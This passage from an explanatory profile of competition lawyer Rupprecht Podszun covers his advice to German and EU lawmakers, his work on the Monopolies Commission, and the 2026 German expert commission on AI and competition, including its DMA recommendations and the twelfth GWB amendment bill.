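The 2026 report adopts the argument in two short paragraphs on page 105. Podszun and his colleagues name Alphabet, with Gmail and YouTube, and Meta, with WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, whereas the paper named no companies. They say that exclusive access to large amounts of human-made data gives these companies an advantage. However, their only examples of data actually used for training are YouTube for Google, and Facebook and Instagram for Meta. Private emails and WhatsApp messages may be the cleanest data, but a company that holds them isn't necessarily allowed to train on them. They treat model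 collapse as a risk but don't discuss how large it is.

The best-known evidence for collapse is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Gal, 2024), a *Nature* paper led by Ilia Shumailov. It reports irreversible defects in several kinds of model, with the rare cases disappearing first, as in the hat example. But the finding concerns "indiscriminate" use of AI output, and developers can choose what they train on. Reports on research from 2026 are more hopeful. *The internet is full of AI slop* (Caswell, 2026) describes a study in which even tiny amounts of real human data may prevent the decline. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) covers another study, in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, which still finds gradual erosion but offers a way to contain it.

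According to The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026), the research organisation Pew detected likely AI writing on over a third of the web pages that have appeared since ChatGPT came out. Yet models have kept improving despite this contamination. The same report cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles about every seven months. This doesn't rule out a slow loss of rare material, the form of collapse that Burden and colleagues expect to go unnoticed, but it makes it hard to argue that only companies with data from before 2022 can build good models. And if a little human data is enough, a newcomer needs far less of it than the paper assumed.

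The competition problem could persist even without model collapse, though. Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* describes fears about exclusive data, which its title questions, and notes that developers have already used a large share of public data. Private data would then be valuable simply because it is new. Companies can also buy access, and OpenAI has signed deals with Reddit, *The Guardian* and News Corp. ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025) warns that such deals will favour the largest buyers. If so, the obstacle for newcomers is the price of human-made data, and the paper's proposal for access at a reasonable fee would still address it.

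## What advice has he given to parliaments and governments?

Podszun has given expert evidence to German lawmakers since at least 2015, when a joint commission of the federal and state governments heard him on media convergence. Most of his later advice has concerned laws he also writes about, especially the GWB and the DMA.

### Hearings and commissioned opinions

According to a list from Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, the governing parties' groups in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, questioned Podszun in 2016 on the ninth amendment to the GWB. The Bundestag's economics committee heard him on the same amendment in January 2017 and on the tenth in 2020. The list gives the subjects of his evidence but not his recommendations, so it doesn't show how far parliament followed his advice.

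The ninth and tenth amendments both created rules that he later defended. The ninth let the Bundeskartellamt review a takeover when the price exceeds €400 million, even if the target company has little revenue. Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp had escaped German merger control because no such rule existed. In 2026 Podszun and his colleagues called the rule a considerable improvement, though they pointed to a gap in it. The tenth amendment added Section 19a.

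The European Parliament heard him on the DMA in 2021, a year before the EU agreed on it. The German government wanted national authorities to have enforcement powers too, but did not get its way. Podszun and his colleagues now think events have shown that Germany's demand was important.

He has also appeared at hearings on matters other than bills. In 2018 the economics committee asked him about Bayer's takeover of the US seed company Monsanto, although the decision lay with the competition authorities. In 2020 he gave evidence to the Bundestag's inquiry on AI, which published a report that year.

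The economics ministry commissioned a written opinion from him on whether and how the Bundeskartellamt should enforce consumer law, and the justice ministry commissioned one on the law against rogue business practices. In 2024, he still wanted the Bundeskartellamt to have new powers against unfair commercial practices. No such powers appear in the government's summary of its latest competition bill, from August 2026.

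### The Monopolies Commission

Podszun has advised the government since 2024 as a member of the Monopolies Commission. The commission covers competition in general and the regulated rail, post, telecommunications and energy sectors. Its members must have expertise in a field such as economics, technology or commercial law.

On his appointment, Podszun told Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf that competition was under pressure because some companies were becoming more powerful and calls for state intervention were growing louder in times of crisis. The petrol price debate of March 2026 brought such calls. The commission's chair, Tomaso Duso, was among the experts on the government's fuel price bill, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Öffentliche Anhörung am Freitag, 20. März 2026* (2026).

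In November 2025 the commission published a special report on competition in the food supply chain. *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf BMWE für die 12. GWB-Novelle* (2026), a position paper by the brand manufacturers' association Markenverband, says the report found that concentration among supermarkets had caused massive competition problems, particularly since Edeka took over the Kaiser's Tengelmann chain. The paper says the commission also proposed evaluating past merger decisions, which Markenverband thought too modest. The association's members sell to the supermarkets and have an interest in the finding. The commission presented its 85th special report on October 14, 2026. The Deutscher Bundestag announced it under the headline *Monopolkommission warnt vor Eingriffen* (2026), or "Monopolies Commission warns against interventions".

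His substitute seat on the media concentration commission is a smaller role.

### Twenty recommendations in half a year

In their 2025 coalition agreement, the conservative CDU and CSU and the Social Democrats agreed to set up an expert commission on "Competition and Artificial Intelligence" at the economics ministry. This commitment was a single sentence in the chapter on business law, directly after the passage on competition law. The ministry then broadened the commission's task, asking it to recommend how Germany and Europe could build a competitive AI industry and become technologically sovereign, with particular attention to competition law.

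The final report of the Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz sets out 7 principles and 20 recommendations, which the whole commission adopted, though individual members may disagree with some of them. Podszun is responsible for the report's long commentary, which he wrote with Sefqan Bendes, Maximilian Brand and Sebastian Steinert from Düsseldorf. The other members did not approve the commentary. He also signed an introduction and an essay on innovation culture in his own name.

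In the introduction, Podszun recalls his first online meeting with the other two chairs. They were Rolf Schumann, co-chief executive of Schwarz Digits, the digital arm of the retail group that owns Lidl, and Sebastian Thrun, a Stanford computer scientist who runs Sage AI Labs. The three asked whether Germany needed another commission, since the Bundestag's inquiry had already produced its 800 pages. They decided to cut the planned duration from a year to six months and to publish recommendations after each meeting.

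The commission met five times between October 27, 2025 and April 28, 2026, for two and a half hours each time. Before each of the first four meetings, three members drafted proposals on its subjects, and the chairs merged them. The members then had to agree on a text before the meeting ended, which Podszun describes as nerve-racking. The fifth meeting, on innovation culture, led only to essays, so all 20 recommendations came from about ten hours of joint discussion. On January 22, 2026, the members had to settle both competition and deregulation, the hardest two subjects to combine.

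Podszun counts 15 members of the commission, but the list at the front of the report has 14 and omits the investor Jens Wiese. Most members came from business, including Siemens, SAP, Deutsche Telekom and several start-ups. There were also professors of law and computer science, but nobody from a trade union or consumer association. The commission left out AI's effects on jobs, consumers and democracy, as well as copyright, which was already before the courts.

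Podszun writes that members served as individuals and that their interests overlapped, but not in an improper or hidden way. Still, the first recommendation is that federal, state and local government should act as "anchor customers" for European AI infrastructure, guaranteeing demand so that companies will build it. Deutsche Telekom, which has built a large data centre for industrial AI, and Schwarz Digits, which sells cloud services, could both gain from such a guarantee. That doesn't make the advice wrong, but the government should probably get a second opinion from someone with no commercial interest in it.

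Other recommendations range widely:

- a state investment fund of about €300 billion for 2026 to 2035, modelled on those of Norway and Singapore
- at least 10% of defence spending for AI and other disruptive technologies, which would be about €15 billion a year by 2029
- guaranteed processing times, for example 48 hours, for visa applications from highly qualified workers
- a limit of 10% on the stake a university can take in a company founded by its researchers

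Podszun considers the call to set priorities more important than any single recommendation. He argues that Germany already has plenty of AI strategies and funding programmes, but that they spread money and attention too thinly, and that no one is clearly responsible because the work is divided among ministries, the states and the EU. He contrasts this with France, where President Macron made AI a personal priority and appointed an envoy for it. The diagnosis is plausible, but 20 recommendations, on subjects from primary schools to pension funds, are a lot for a call to set priorities. He admits that many of them are less concrete than some readers would like.

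He also says that the main reason the leading AI models come from the US is that American companies were innovative and did outstanding research, not that Germany regulated badly. If he is right, deregulation alone won't do much to close the gap.

### Recommendation 11

In its eleventh recommendation, the one closest to Podszun's field, the commission asks the German government to support enforcement of the DMA and Section 19a, and to press the European Commission to finish its DMA cases within a year. It wants the DMA to cover AI applications and the largest cloud providers, with duties adapted to both. It also wants authorities to look more closely at mergers, minority stakes, AI partnerships and "acqui-hires", in which a company hires most of a start-up's staff without buying the start-up.

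In the commentary, Podszun and his colleagues explain the concern at each layer an AI service depends on. Nvidia has an estimated share of more than 80% of the market for graphics chips used for AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold about 70% of the European cloud market, while European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2025. The cloud companies have also invested in leading AI developers, and they or other gatekeepers can build their own assistants into products that people already use. An AI agent that books a trip or chooses a shop could then steer customers towards its owner's services. Podszun and his colleagues warn against waiting, because authorities waited too long with the platforms.

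The DMA has no separate category for AI services, but it does cover "virtual assistants", and the commentary argues that chatbots such as ChatGPT fit this definition. To become a gatekeeper automatically, a company needs 45 million end users and 10,000 business users in the EU, but it isn't obvious who a chatbot's business users are. The commentary takes up a proposal to count the businesses that the AI selects for its answers, much as a search engine indexes websites.

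Section 19a is more flexible because it applies to a designated company as a whole, so the Bundeskartellamt could already use it against that company's AI services. By April 2026, it had not done so specifically to open up the AI sector.

The European Commission opened investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services in November 2025, with a target date of November 18, 2026. It has also begun proceedings on whether Google must share search data with rival chatbots and give rival assistants the same access to Android as its own.

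The commentary's figures on the European Commission's cases against gatekeepers for breaking the DMA show why the AI commission worried about speed:

| Company | Subject | Opened | Position in April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Combining personal data | March 25, 2024 | Breach decision after 13 months |
| Apple | Letting apps point users to offers elsewhere | March 25, 2024 | Breach decision after 13 months |
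| Apple | Default apps and choice screens | April 23, 2024 (as printed) | Closure after 13 months (as printed) |
| Alphabet | Favouring its own services | March 25, 2024 | Open after more than 25 months |
| Alphabet | Letting apps point users to offers elsewhere | March 25, 2024 | Open after more than 25 months |
| Apple | Terms for rival apps and app stores | June 24, 2024 | Open after more than 22 months |
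| Alphabet | Access terms and favouring its own services | November 12, 2025 | Open after more than 5 months |

The third row contains a mistake. The printed dates give 12 months, which would contradict the commentary's claim that no finished case met the target. The start date should probably be March 25, 2024, when the first batch of cases opened. The recommendation also refers to a statutory one-year deadline, although the twelve months are only a target. A one-month delay is therefore hard to criticise, and the commentary calls 13 months acceptable. The problem is the cases that have run for about two years.

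Germany can't decide the cases itself, but the commentary suggests that it could lend staff to the European Commission, as the Netherlands does, and say publicly that it wants the law enforced.

### Strict competition rules, lighter rules elsewhere

Two recommendations later, the AI commission asks for a "regulatory breathing space", with simpler data protection law, longer transition periods for the EU's AI Act and a moratorium on new EU digital laws. At first sight, this is hard to reconcile with a demand to extend the DMA.

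The commission's second principle separates rules that make fair and open competition possible, such as the DMA and competition law, from rules that serve other aims and in places cause disproportionate effort, such as data protection law and the AI Act. The commission wants the government to insist on enforcement of the first group and simplify the second. It also wants to keep stricter duties for gatekeepers than for other companies. According to the commentary, large foreign companies can expand their compliance departments while smaller European ones struggle, so some digital rules end up protecting the strongest companies.

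This resolves much of the tension. The moratorium isn't absolute either, since the commission objects to additional rules without evidence of a market failure, and the commentary provides such evidence for AI and cloud services. But the two groups of rules are more connected than the principle suggests. The DMA bans combining data unless the user consents, and consent is a concept from data protection law. Simpler data protection rules would also help Alphabet and Meta, unless legislators limited the relief to smaller companies.

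The AI commission asks the German government not to support the planned Digital Fairness Act, which the EU wants to use against manipulative website design, addictive features and subscription traps. Podszun and his colleagues call the act's aims understandable but argue that existing law already covers many of these practices. One of the laws they name is the General Data Protection Regulation, which the commission itself wants to lighten. The position is slightly surprising from a co-founder of a consumer law journal, but it fits Podszun's usual preference for enforcing existing rules.

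In the commentary, they sound less sure of the moratorium than the commission does. They call it a far-reaching demand for a democratic legislature to do nothing, and say only that it might come at the right time. They are also fairer to the AI Act than its critics usually are. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but without it, member states might have passed conflicting laws.

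Thrun disagrees with a different part of the programme. The first principle calls for "sovereign" AI infrastructure, but he writes in his essay that sovereignty alone is not an innovation strategy and achieves nothing if it replaces ambition. He argues that a leading AI company has to be global in its staff, markets and technology, and that protection at home won't create one. The commentary defines sovereignty modestly, as freedom from one-sided dependence, which Thrun does not object to. The disagreement is sharper over public purchasing, where a preference for European suppliers could shelter companies that would fail elsewhere.

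### Reception and the government's bill

Podszun and Schumann handed the report to the economics minister, Katherina Reiche, and the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, on April 28, 2026. In Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf's *Final meeting of the expert commission on AI and competition* (2026), Podszun said that Germany and Europe had to "lead the next wave of AI innovations". In his introduction, he is more cautious and says only that they can help shape the technology.

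heise online's *Commission Competition and AI*, a news report on the presentation, was sceptical about the details. It expected broad agreement on promoting European solutions, but asked whether the state may legally favour German or European companies as an anchor customer. The dispute was already under way, because a consortium around Google had just challenged the award of a contract for a secure government cloud. Wildberger defended the idea of an anchor customer, and Reiche said that she and the defence minister both supported the 10% share of defence spending.

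In her foreword to the report, Reiche calls the recommendations a mandate for action. She writes about removing bureaucracy and, in general terms, about competition rules that keep up with technology. She doesn't mention the DMA, although the first request in recommendation 11 was for her government to support it politically.

The clearest follow-up so far is in merger control. The 2017 rule on expensive takeovers applies only if the target company is already substantially active in Germany. According to the commentary, this is why the Bundeskartellamt could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI or its hiring of almost all the staff of Inflection AI. Podszun and his colleagues proposed extending the rule to companies likely to become active in Germany. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Zwölften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (2026), the government's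 bill for the twelfth GWB amendment, contains almost exactly this wording. The Bundeskartellamt would generally look two years ahead.

This doesn't prove he persuaded the government. The economics ministry is in charge of the bill, and its competition staff had prepared the AI commission's meetings, so the idea could have come from either the ministry or the commission. The commission had also asked for new theories of how AI deals can harm competition. The bill leaves the general test for prohibiting a merger unchanged, but authorities and courts could develop such theories without a new statute.

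Elsewhere the bill reduces merger control. It raises the revenue thresholds by 14 to 50 percent, so companies have to notify fewer deals. For expensive takeovers of companies with little revenue, it adds a procedure in which the Bundeskartellamt has two weeks to decide whether it needs a full notification. The industry federation BDI still found the relief too small and objected in its *12. Amendment to the German Act Against Restraints of Competition (GWB)* (2026) that the wider rule on expensive takeovers creates new uncertainties. Podszun and his colleagues had used a similar argument against letting the authority call in any merger at its discretion. Their own proposal is narrower, but a buyer would still have to predict where a young company will do business in two years.

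*Unterschiedliche Auffassungen zur Kartellrechtsnovelle* (Jeglinski, 2026) reports that experts disagreed about the bill at a Bundestag hearing in October 2026. The Bundeskartellamt welcomed a new power to screen public tenders for signs of collusion. Podszun's university profile lists his evidence on the ninth and tenth amendments but doesn't mention an appearance on the twelfth.
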